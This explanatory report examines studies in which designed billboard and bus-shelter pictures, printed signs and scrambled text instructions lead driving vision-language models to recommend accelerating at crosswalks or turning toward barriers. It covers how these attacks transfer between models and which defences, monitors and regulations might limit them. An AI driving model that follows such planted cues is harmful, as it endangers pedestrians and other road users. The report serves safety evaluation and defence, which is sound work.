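The first column counts any unsafe recommendation, while the others count only the one the picture was meant to cause, so the comparison probably understates the increase. None of these figures estimates a failure rate in ordinary driving, where few advertising panels are likely to show such a picture.

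The failures came in runs averaging 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scene. All LeapVAD approaches and 80% of Dolphins approaches had at least five failing frames in a row.

At the crosswalk, the misleading images were most effective at the distances where a decision matters most. OmniDrive failed in 82 to 91% of frames between 25 and 10 m, and Dolphins' failure rate peaked at 88.9% at 15 m. In the worked crosswalk example, the car has to start responding before the 10 m mark.

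### Fewer mentions of the pedestrian

The pictures also changed how the models described the scene. Dolphins, for instance, sometimes wrote that the road ahead was clear.

| Model | Mentions pedestrian: without picture | With picture | Mentions barrier: without picture | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% | 21.2% | 88.5% | 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 89.7% | 34.8% | 91.2% | 58.3% |
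| LeapVAD | 94.6% | 48.2% | 87.4% | 52.1% |

Missing the hazard can't explain all the bad recommendations. With the picture present, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of highway frames and recommended turning towards it in 81.7%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 33.8% of them. By the same calculation, the highway minimum is 33.9% for OmniDrive and 27.1% for Dolphins. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of frames. These results resemble the gap between recognising a hazard and braking for it, although the keyword search would also count "there is no barrier" as a mention.

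### Images made for another model

Someone who puts up a misleading picture is unlikely to know which model a passing car uses, so in the transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues showed each model the pictures made for the other two. These pictures misled the models in 64.7 to 79.4% of crosswalk frames, compared with 78.5 to 89.1% for pictures made for the model being tested.

A second set of results in the same paper is lower but shows a similar pattern. The table gives the crosswalk failure rates from that set.

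| Picture made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three models | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The paper gives the last row without naming the scene.

The researchers summarise these results with a transfer rate,

$$T_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}}{r_{ii}},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the failure rate of model $j$ with the picture made for model $i$. A value of 1 means that the picture works as well on the other model as on the one it was made for. They report an average of 0.815 at the crosswalk and 0.833 on the highway. They also conclude that OmniDrive is partly protected because its vision encoder differs from those of the other two models.

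That conclusion depends on an arithmetic error. For LeapVAD's picture shown to OmniDrive, the formula gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, which matches 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's own 84.4%. The highway table has the same error. Correcting the error raises the average transfer rate at the crosswalk to 0.84 and moves OmniDrive from the least affected model to the most affected. In plain percentages, though, the three models hardly differ, since each failed on average in 63 to 65% of crosswalk frames with pictures made for the other two.

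Other evidence suggests that such failures can transfer. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, tested Dolphins on real driving videos with subtly altered pixels. Alterations made using other models changed its answers in 46 to 47% of cases, compared with 71 to 97% for two general-purpose models. These figures are based on how many words two answers share, so a harmless change of wording could count as a successful attack. The attack also requires editing the camera feed, which is much harder than renting a billboard.

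### Can several models protect one another?

If different models made different mistakes, a car could run several and compare their recommendations. Fernandez and colleagues report that combining models lowered the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points for Dolphins, 8.3 for OmniDrive and 15.2 for LeapVAD, leaving rates of 58 to 64%. These figures are inconsistent, because subtracting the reductions from the models' own crosswalk failure rates leaves 63.3%, 76.1% and 56.5%, and the last two are outside the reported range.

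The paper also doesn't describe how the models were combined, and the method could decide whether the safeguard helps at all. Take the picture made for OmniDrive, with failure rates $p_1$ = 61.7%, $p_2$ = 84.4% and $p_3$ = 68.5%. If the models fail independently, a majority vote fails in

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 = 81\%$$

of frames. The average for a single model is 72%, so voting makes things worse. A majority vote is useful when each model is usually right, but these pictures make each model usually wrong.

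A more cautious rule would brake if any of the three models recommended it. Assuming a model recommends braking whenever it doesn't fail, this rule fails only when all three models fail. That would happen in 36% of frames if failures were independent and in up to 62% if they fell on the same frames. The rule would also cause more unnecessary braking. If each model independently brakes for no reason in 5% of frames, the combination does so in 14%.

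### Problems with the measurement

The papers contain several inconsistencies that affect how far their figures can be trusted. The simplest is that the papers give three different failure rates for each model at the crosswalk, all for pictures meant to mislead that model.

| Model | Comparison study | Transfer study, lower set | Transfer study, higher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
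| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 71.7% | 78.5% |

Differences in the images could explain why failure rates differ between the studies, but not why the transfer study reports two different sets of rates. That study gives only one formula, the share of failing frames, and calls the lower set of rates "scenario-level" without defining the term. The lower rates can't be the share of failed approaches, because with five approaches per condition, that share would have to be a multiple of 20%.

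According to both papers, each approach supplied 8 to 12 frames. But at 85 km/h, a car covers 11.8 m between frames, so the last 80 m of the highway approach yield only seven. The reported average failure runs of 7.4 frames for Dolphins and 7.8 for LeapVAD are therefore impossible on the highway as described. Starting a few metres farther back would give eight frames, but LeapVAD failed in 81.7% of highway frames, which is about 6.5 out of eight and still fewer than its average run of 7.8. The actual speed, frame interval or starting distance must have differed from the description.

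The comparison study appears to report that the pictures stopped misleading the model at 30 m and beyond. This is plausible because Dolphins shrinks each image to 336 pixels across, so the billboard would be only about five pixels wide at 80 m. But only two of the seven highway frames fall within 30 m. If the limit also applies on the highway, the failure rate there could be at most 29%, not 76 to 82%.

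**Control of the car.** Both papers describe their tests as closed-loop, but the transfer study describes querying the models on frames from recorded approaches. The results also suggest that the models weren't steering, because a car that followed the first recommendation to turn right would soon have hit the barrier, leaving no time for six more. The failure rates are therefore best read as open-loop results.

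The comparison study gives margins of about ±3 percentage points but does not define them. In the earlier example with five approaches of ten frames each, even the interval that treated every frame as independent was ±12 points. All the approaches also pass the same shelter or the same billboard, so they don't show how results vary between sites.

The baseline runs had no picture at all, not even an ordinary advertisement, so the studies can't separate the effect of a specially designed picture from the effect of any bright, unfamiliar picture on the panel. This also affects the transfer results, because if any odd picture misled the models, pictures made for one model would seem to transfer well to the others.

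*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this control matters. The study digitally placed pictures on vehicles in NAVSIM scenes and tested four planners that don't use language. Random pictures met the study's measure of success in 42 to 55% of cases but barely changed the share of plans with a collision. For DiffusionDrive, that share was 1.3% without a picture, 2.2% with a random one and 13.6% with a designed one. The success measure alone would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of random pictures on safety.

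Most of these objections do not undermine the central finding. An increase from about 5% to about 75% is too large to be explained by the choice of formula or a few missing frames. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If each condition had five approaches, and every approach with a picture was worse than every approach without one, random variation would produce that split only once in 252 times. The highway result is also hard to attribute to distraction alone, because there is no obvious reason an ordinary picture would make a model recommend a right turn in particular.

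The studies are therefore good evidence that a picture beside the road can make these three models give dangerous advice for much of an approach. They don't establish the exact rates, which model is most robust, or how often this would happen at other crosswalks.

### Newer models in control of the car

Dolphins dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested several, including the language-based SimLingo and Orion, on its paired CARLA routes. Some of the altered routes have misleading but ordinary pictures beside the road, such as a running child or a red traffic light. These routes belong to a group that also includes harmless cones and crowds on the pavement, and scores fell less in this group than in any other. However, SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly. The result suggests that ordinary advertising is a much smaller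 problem than the images in the Clemson studies. It doesn't contradict those studies, because these pictures weren't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

Another scenario blocks the road with a wall, which in four out of five cases shows a life-size photograph of a road. The scores of the four models that the researchers examined in detail fell from about 100 to 0. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it.

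The photograph can't fully explain the failures, however. PlanT 2.0 also failed, even though it receives object positions directly from the simulator instead of camera images. Several models didn't stop for roads blocked by trucks or hay bales either, so part of the problem is that they haven't learned to stop for unfamiliar obstacles.

There appears to be no published test of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models with misleading roadside images. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) instead added errors, such as scrambled words and odd capitalisation, to the text instructions that Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 receive. In closed-loop tests on 50 reconstructed scenes, these errors made the car deviate substantially further from the recorded path in up to 72% of runs. The paper counted only the deviation beyond that of a run with unaltered instructions, because repeated closed-loop runs can diverge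 even when the instructions are the same. A closed-loop test with roadside images would need the same correction.

### Tests with printed signs and real cars

Simulation does not show whether a misleading image still works when it is printed and photographed by a real camera in poor light. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with readable signs and a small robotic vehicle. A second robot blocked the vehicle's way, so the correct answer was to stop. The table shows how often two general-purpose models recommended proceeding.

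| Model | No sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 ± 6.7% | 87.8 ± 11.6% | 92.5 ± 3.7% |
| InternVL | 17.4 ± 12.6% | 54.3 ± 17.7% | 42.1 ± 17.6% |

GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then recommended proceeding because the sign seemed to indicate that this was safe. The attack still worked when the signs were printed and the lighting changed, although a small robot in a hallway is very different from a car at 30 km/h. The test also has the same gap as the Clemson studies, because in the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs.

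Commercial cars have been much harder to mislead. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from popular brands against published methods for hiding traffic signs. The methods had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, but at least one of the other two worked every time. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. These cars use dedicated sign recognition rather than language models, so the figures don't transfer to VLMs, but they show that a laboratory failure rate may not apply to a finished car.

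### Would filtering over several frames help?

Fernandez and colleagues doubt that it would help to require three to five frames to agree before the car acts, because the failures they observed lasted six to eight frames.

The reported run lengths are unreliable, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If each of the seven highway frames failed independently with a probability of 76%, at least three in a row would still fail in 81% of approaches. Requiring eight frames in a row to agree would cover more frames than the seven in which the billboard is visible, but it would also delay every correct change of action by 3.5 seconds, during which the car travels 83 m.

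Memory may be a better defense than a vote. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the commercial cars' resistance to a design that keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. When the researchers took this into account, some methods with published success rates of 50 to 90% had rates of 6.6% or less.

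A driving model could remember pedestrians in a similar way, although pedestrians, unlike signs, move. With the misleading picture present, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 21.2% of crosswalk frames. If each frame were independent, at least one mention would fall within the five-frame window in 70% of approaches. If Dolphins instead mentioned the pedestrian in every frame of some approaches and in none of the others, the figure would be 21%. The benefit of memory therefore depends on how long the failures last.

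Memory has the opposite effect for a false "turn right" recommendation. If the car stores the recommendation and acts on it, a single failing frame is enough to cause a wrong turn.

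## What more is needed to argue that a system is safe enough for the road?

Even if a driving model ignored every misleading picture and passed every crosswalk and highway test, a city would still have little reason to let it drive. A test covers one version of the model in selected scenarios, while people on the street encounter the whole vehicle in unplanned situations. Developers try to address these limits with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

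### A short safety case for crosswalks

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in one town using Model A from the earlier reporting table. The company, its figures and the model are invented.

The main claim is that the shuttle is no more likely to injure a pedestrian at a crosswalk than a competent and careful human driver. The claim applies only on twelve mapped streets, in daylight, on dry roads and at speeds up to 30 km/h.

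| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test scenarios cover the ways people cross these streets | Six months of street recordings, local crash records | Rare behaviour that the recordings missed |
| 2. The model recommends yielding in time | Open-loop test: 8.0% of frames unsafe; no safe recommendation in 9 of 230 approaches | Fixed input, only 40 crosswalks |
| 3. The shuttle stops in time when the model drives it | Closed-loop simulation, then track runs with the full delay from camera to brakes | Simulated pedestrians may not move like real ones |
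| 4. A separate braking system stops the shuttle if the model fails | Track runs in which engineers force the model's output to "continue" | Low sun could blind both systems |
| 5. The shuttle detects rain or dusk and stops somewhere safe | Test drives at dusk and under sprinklers | Drizzle too light for the rain sensor |
| 6. The company finds and fixes problems after launch | Logs of near misses, rehearsed responses to incidents | Near misses that the logs don't capture |

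A reviewer has to check whether the evidence supports each sub-claim and whether the sub-claims together are enough. This list doesn't cover a child standing close in front of the shuttle when it pulls away from a stop, so the company would have to add a sub-claim for that case and test it.

The frame-level failure rate appears only under sub-claim 2. Even there the approach-level rate is better evidence, because the company needs to know whether a safe recommendation arrives in time. A frame-level rate from recorded input can't support sub-claim 3, since the model's actions never changed its later input. It also doesn't cover the separate braking system, rain detection or the scenarios the test left out.

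A bad result can still rule out a claim. The model made no safe recommendation in 9 of 230 approaches, so the company can't justify the claim that it reliably recommends yielding in time. The company must either improve the model or weaken sub-claim 2 and rely more on the separate braking system, which would require stronger evidence that the braking system works.

### From failures per approach to failures per mile

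The main claim concerns driving on real streets, so the company also has to estimate how often the shuttle will meet a demanding situation. If $r$ is the number of demanding encounters per mile and $p$ is the approach-level failure rate in such encounters, the number of failures per mile is

$$\lambda = r \times p.$$

The figures in this calculation are invented too. With one demanding encounter per 1,000 miles and a failure rate of 1%, the shuttle would have one failure per 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would have about ten failures a week. With Model A's failure rate of 3.9%, the shuttle would have about one failure per 26,000 miles.

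These are failures of the driving model, not collisions. If the separate braking system misses 10% of them and the pedestrian fails to get out of the way in half of those misses, there is one collision per two million miles.

Any error in the encounter rate carries straight through to the result. The table shows the miles per failure for different combinations.

| Demanding encounters | $p$ = 0.5% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 2% |
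|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 5,000 miles | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 per 200 miles | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The encounter rate is often the less certain of the two inputs. If the company counted ten demanding encounters in 10,000 miles of recorded driving, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from 4.8 to 18.4. With $p$ fixed at 1%, that is one failure per 54,000 to 208,000 miles. If $r$ could be wrong by a factor of three and $p$ by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of

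$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 3)^2+(\ln 2)^2} \approx 3.7.$$

Mismatched definitions can distort a risk estimate more than a small sample can. If the people who label the recordings count anyone who steps off the kerb within 30 m of the car, but the test includes only people who step out from behind a van, multiplying the encounter rate from the recordings by the failure rate from the test gives a meaningless number. The encounter rate also depends on how the model drives, since a car that approaches crosswalks fast turns more ordinary encounters into demanding ones.

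Ordinary encounters also add to the failure rate. If the shuttle passes one pedestrian per mile in an easy situation and fails in one of every 100,000 of these encounters, that adds a second failure per 100,000 miles and doubles the total.

### Four standards and their fit with language models

Four documents guide manufacturers in building this kind of argument, and each is awkward to apply to a driving model that reasons in text.

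ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with functional safety, which concerns malfunctioning components. The paper's examples of such hazards are radar "ghosts" and a camera blinded by direct sunlight. Alpamayo 1.5's collisions with stopped vehicles also belong here, because the software ran as designed. The developer has to identify the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and search for unknown ones. This is manageable for glare, but the trigger for a language model might be a picture on a bus shelter or a small change in the prompt, and no engineer can list every picture and wording.

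ISO 34502 (2022) describes scenario-based evaluation of automated driving on limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover crosswalks. It groups critical scenarios by whether they disturb perception, traffic judgement or vehicle control. But a VLA produces a trajectory from images without a clear boundary between perception and judgement. Cercola and colleagues had to examine Alpamayo 1.5's internal representations to find out whether perception or judgement had failed.

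UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. It lists topics that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Developers of language-based models would have to show that a reasoning trace influences the vehicle's action before using it as evidence of why the vehicle acted as it did, because changing a trace often changes the trajectory only slightly.

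ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for AI components and the quality of their data. A developer can document the driving recordings used for fine-tuning, but the underlying language model may come from another company that trained it on web text and images the developer didn't choose and can't fully inspect.

### What regulators require in December 2026

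The United Nations forum for vehicle rules has produced two parallel texts on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task without supervision. It established the first, a Global Technical Regulation, on 24 June 2026 with votes from China, the EU, the UK and the US, among others, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The other is draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

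According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the responsible authority reviews the argument, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A proposed amendment to the official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to define that driver, as long as they explain their method. This flexibility means that two manufacturers could measure their systems against quite different drivers.

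The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already binding in the EU, and it is more specific about crosswalks than the invented safety case. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle driving at 60 km/h or less must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The authority uses spot checks and tests to assess the manufacturer's safety argument. Whole vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit, but only for automated parking.

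In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval first. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country has to start its own process to adopt all or part of the global text, and can decline if it gives a written reason. NHTSA also asked for comments on possible conflicts with existing federal standards. States can add their own conditions, which allowed California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

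The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's corresponding regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

None of this covers supervised systems such as XPENG's. The United Nations says drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" under the separate rules for driver assistance. A safety case for such a car depends on how quickly the driver can take over. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, by Song, Hu and colleagues, describes a fatal crash in March 2025 in which a Xiaomi SU7 with highway assistance switched on hit the barriers of a work zone. The paper attributes the crash partly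 to the system's reliance on a rapid human takeover.

### Independent safeguards

The EU rules give a strong practical reason for a second braking system. The European Commission defines which pedestrians and vehicles entering the lane a car must avoid by assuming that the car starts emergency braking within 0.1 s and reaches full braking 0.3 s later. If a vehicle cuts in with a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car must avoid a collision when the time to collision is above 0.94 s, a gap of 7.8 m. A car that took half a second to react at that gap would need to brake at 9.5 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. Many VLAs need at least half a second for inference alone, so a faster system usually has to do the braking.

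Conventional emergency braking is the obvious candidate. It runs on simple software and often uses radar, and the official pedestrian tests already measure how well it works. But braking can't always prevent contact when a model steers towards a highway barrier, and a system that looks for vehicles and pedestrians may not react to a row of cones.

A rule-based check examines the model's plan before the vehicle follows it. At a crosswalk, for example, it could reject any plan that is too fast to stop for a person at the kerb. With a distance $s$ to the crosswalk, a delay $t$ and a deceleration $a$, the highest acceptable speed is

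$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(a\,t)^2 + 2\,a\,s} - a\,t.$$

With $a$ = 6 m/s² and $t$ = 0.5 s, the limit is 30 km/h at 10 m and 19 km/h at 5 m. Engineers can verify this rule completely, which they can't do for a neural network. However, the check depends on detecting that someone is at the kerb. If it relies on the driving model for this, it will also miss any pedestrian the model misses.

Safeguards therefore need separate sensors and software as far as possible. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says cameras "aren't enough" and calls using several types of sensor indispensable. Radar and lidar help a safety case partly because low sun doesn't affect them the way it affects a camera.

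### A monitor that predicts unsafe plans

A runtime monitor is software that monitors the system while it drives and raises an alarm when it detects a possible problem. In October 2026, Marques and colleagues presented one that uses a general-purpose VLM to evaluate another model's trajectories. The VLM receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it. A simple classifier then uses the VLM's internal state to estimate the probability that the plan would cause a collision.

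The estimate alone is unreliable, so the researchers calibrate it with conformal prediction, a method that sets the alarm threshold from past examples. In its simplest form, they take $n$ plans that did lead to a collision and give each a score of 1 minus its estimated collision probability. A high score means that the classifier came close to missing the danger. To flag at least 90% of unsafe plans, they set the threshold at the score with rank

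$$k = \lceil (n+1)\times 0.9 \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. They reserved 856 unsafe frames for the final calibration, so $k$ would be 772. If the score at that rank were 0.85, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the estimated collision probability was 15% or more. The actual monitor also adjusts the threshold to the scene, giving more weight to similar examples.

The test used plans that SimLingo made in CARLA scenarios with walls, braking vehicles and pedestrians on the road. None of these scenarios appeared in the calibration data. A plan counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision, so the results are counts of unsafe plans rather than of collisions.

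| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged | False alarms on safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, asked directly | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, asked directly | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibrated Qwen monitor caught about 89% of unsafe plans, which is a big improvement, but it also raised an alarm for about half of the safe ones. In the test, 16% of plans were unsafe, so roughly a quarter of its alarms were correct. If one plan in a thousand were unsafe in ordinary driving and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one alarm in 580 would be correct. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. The monitor might still be useful for slowing down slightly or for choosing which recordings engineers should review.

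The frames are correlated, as the researchers acknowledge, and this breaks an assumption behind the 90% guarantee. Conformal prediction requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive frames from one drive are not exchangeable, and neither are old and new scenarios. The 89% is therefore only an observed result from fewer than 30 simulated scenarios, and it may not hold on other streets. If the missed frames cluster in a few approaches, the monitor would provide no protection in those approaches. The monitor also uses the same front camera view as SimLingo, so glare could cause both to fail.

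### What 270 million driverless miles show

Road data include what a test leaves out, such as real brakes, real pedestrians and situations that no engineer thought of. Waymo has by far the most informative published record, covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

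The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and that Waymo had about 185. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55, which implies that it had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact.

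An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favors Waymo, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study ended in 2024, before Waymo opened to the public in Austin, so the city probably contributed few miles.

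Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, over 220 million miles through March 2026. This is the most relevant figure for crosswalks, but it covers all pedestrian crashes, not only those at crosswalks.

The record is much less informative about highways. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, according to an earlier version of its safety page. Waymo also compares its system with an average human driver, while the UN rules refer to a competent and careful one. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is easier to beat.

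Deaths are too rare to measure well even over Waymo's 270 million miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per road death, so we would expect human drivers to have about three deaths over that distance. The EU rules give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/$n$ rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure. At an average of 25 mph, this is 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's total.

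Another company can't cite Waymo's safety record as evidence that a camera-only VLA is safe, because Waymo's cars have other sensors and safeguards and the VLM is only one component. The data are good evidence that a driverless service can be much safer than average human driving, but not that a language model is the reason.

### How far can simulation replace miles?

Supporters of simulation argue that it is the only practical way to test rare hazards. Song and colleagues point out that some failures appear only after hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres, so finding them all by driving is impractical. A simulator can also rerun thousands of hidden-child tests after every change to the model. Both EU and UN rules accept virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible.

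Sceptics reply that a simulator contains only what its developers put into it, so it could not have revealed the Bay Area problem unless someone had thought to combine cones with a braking car. Good results in a simulator also may not carry over to a real vehicle, as the small van test by Luo and colleagues suggested.

Simulation can supply much of the evidence for $p$ in the exposure formula, the failure rate in a known type of encounter. It can't supply $r$, how often that encounter occurs, which has to be observed on real streets. It also can't reveal how many types of encounter are missing from the list. Even for $p$, the company should record the simulator's predictions before the track tests and compare them with the results. If the simulator predicts that the shuttle will stop 2 m from the dummy but it repeatedly stops 20 cm away, engineers have to correct the simulator before relying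 on its estimate of $p$.

Ploeg and colleagues propose an approval process in which the authority first reviews the design, then requires simulated tests, and then requires track and road tests on a selection of the same scenarios. After approval, the developer keeps uploading driving data, which is used to monitor safety and add new scenarios to the simulator.

### Retesting after a software update

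Safety evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested, because a change that improves one test result can worsen another, as AutoVLA's extra training showed. For a language-based model, a new prompt, a smaller distilled version or a different processor also counts as an update, because each can change the model's answers or how long it takes to give them.

Waymo drove its 270 million miles over years, using many versions of its software. The miles are useful evidence that the company's process for developing and releasing software works well, but weaker evidence about the safety of its latest version.

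Starting again from zero after every update would be wasteful, as most of the system may be unchanged. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 independent approaches without a failure and the new one has passed 300. If the old results count fully, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.09%. If they count for nothing, it is 1%. If they count for half, it is

$$\frac{3}{300 + 0.5\times 3{,}000} \approx 0.17\%.$$

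Statistics can't determine how much weight to give the old version's results, so the company has to justify the weight it chooses. It can run both versions on the same stored approaches, including every approach that the old version failed, and compare the plans. If the plans are nearly identical and the delay is unchanged, a high weight is reasonable. If the new version brakes later in a tenth of the approaches, the old results should count for little.

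The EU rules make it possible to trace a failure to a software version. An identification number links the software to its approval, and the vehicle must record which version was running at each logged event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. UN Regulation 156 covers the manufacturer's update process.

A gradual release limits the harm from an update that passes the tests but is worse on the road. If 50 shuttles each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 300,000 miles in 40 days. At one model failure per 100,000 miles, the company should expect three failures and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the update doubled the failure rate, the company should expect six, but six or more would also occur about 8% of the time without any change. To count these failures, the company must log every time the separate braking system has to intervene. If that system catches 90% of failures,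 a company that counts only collisions would miss most of them.
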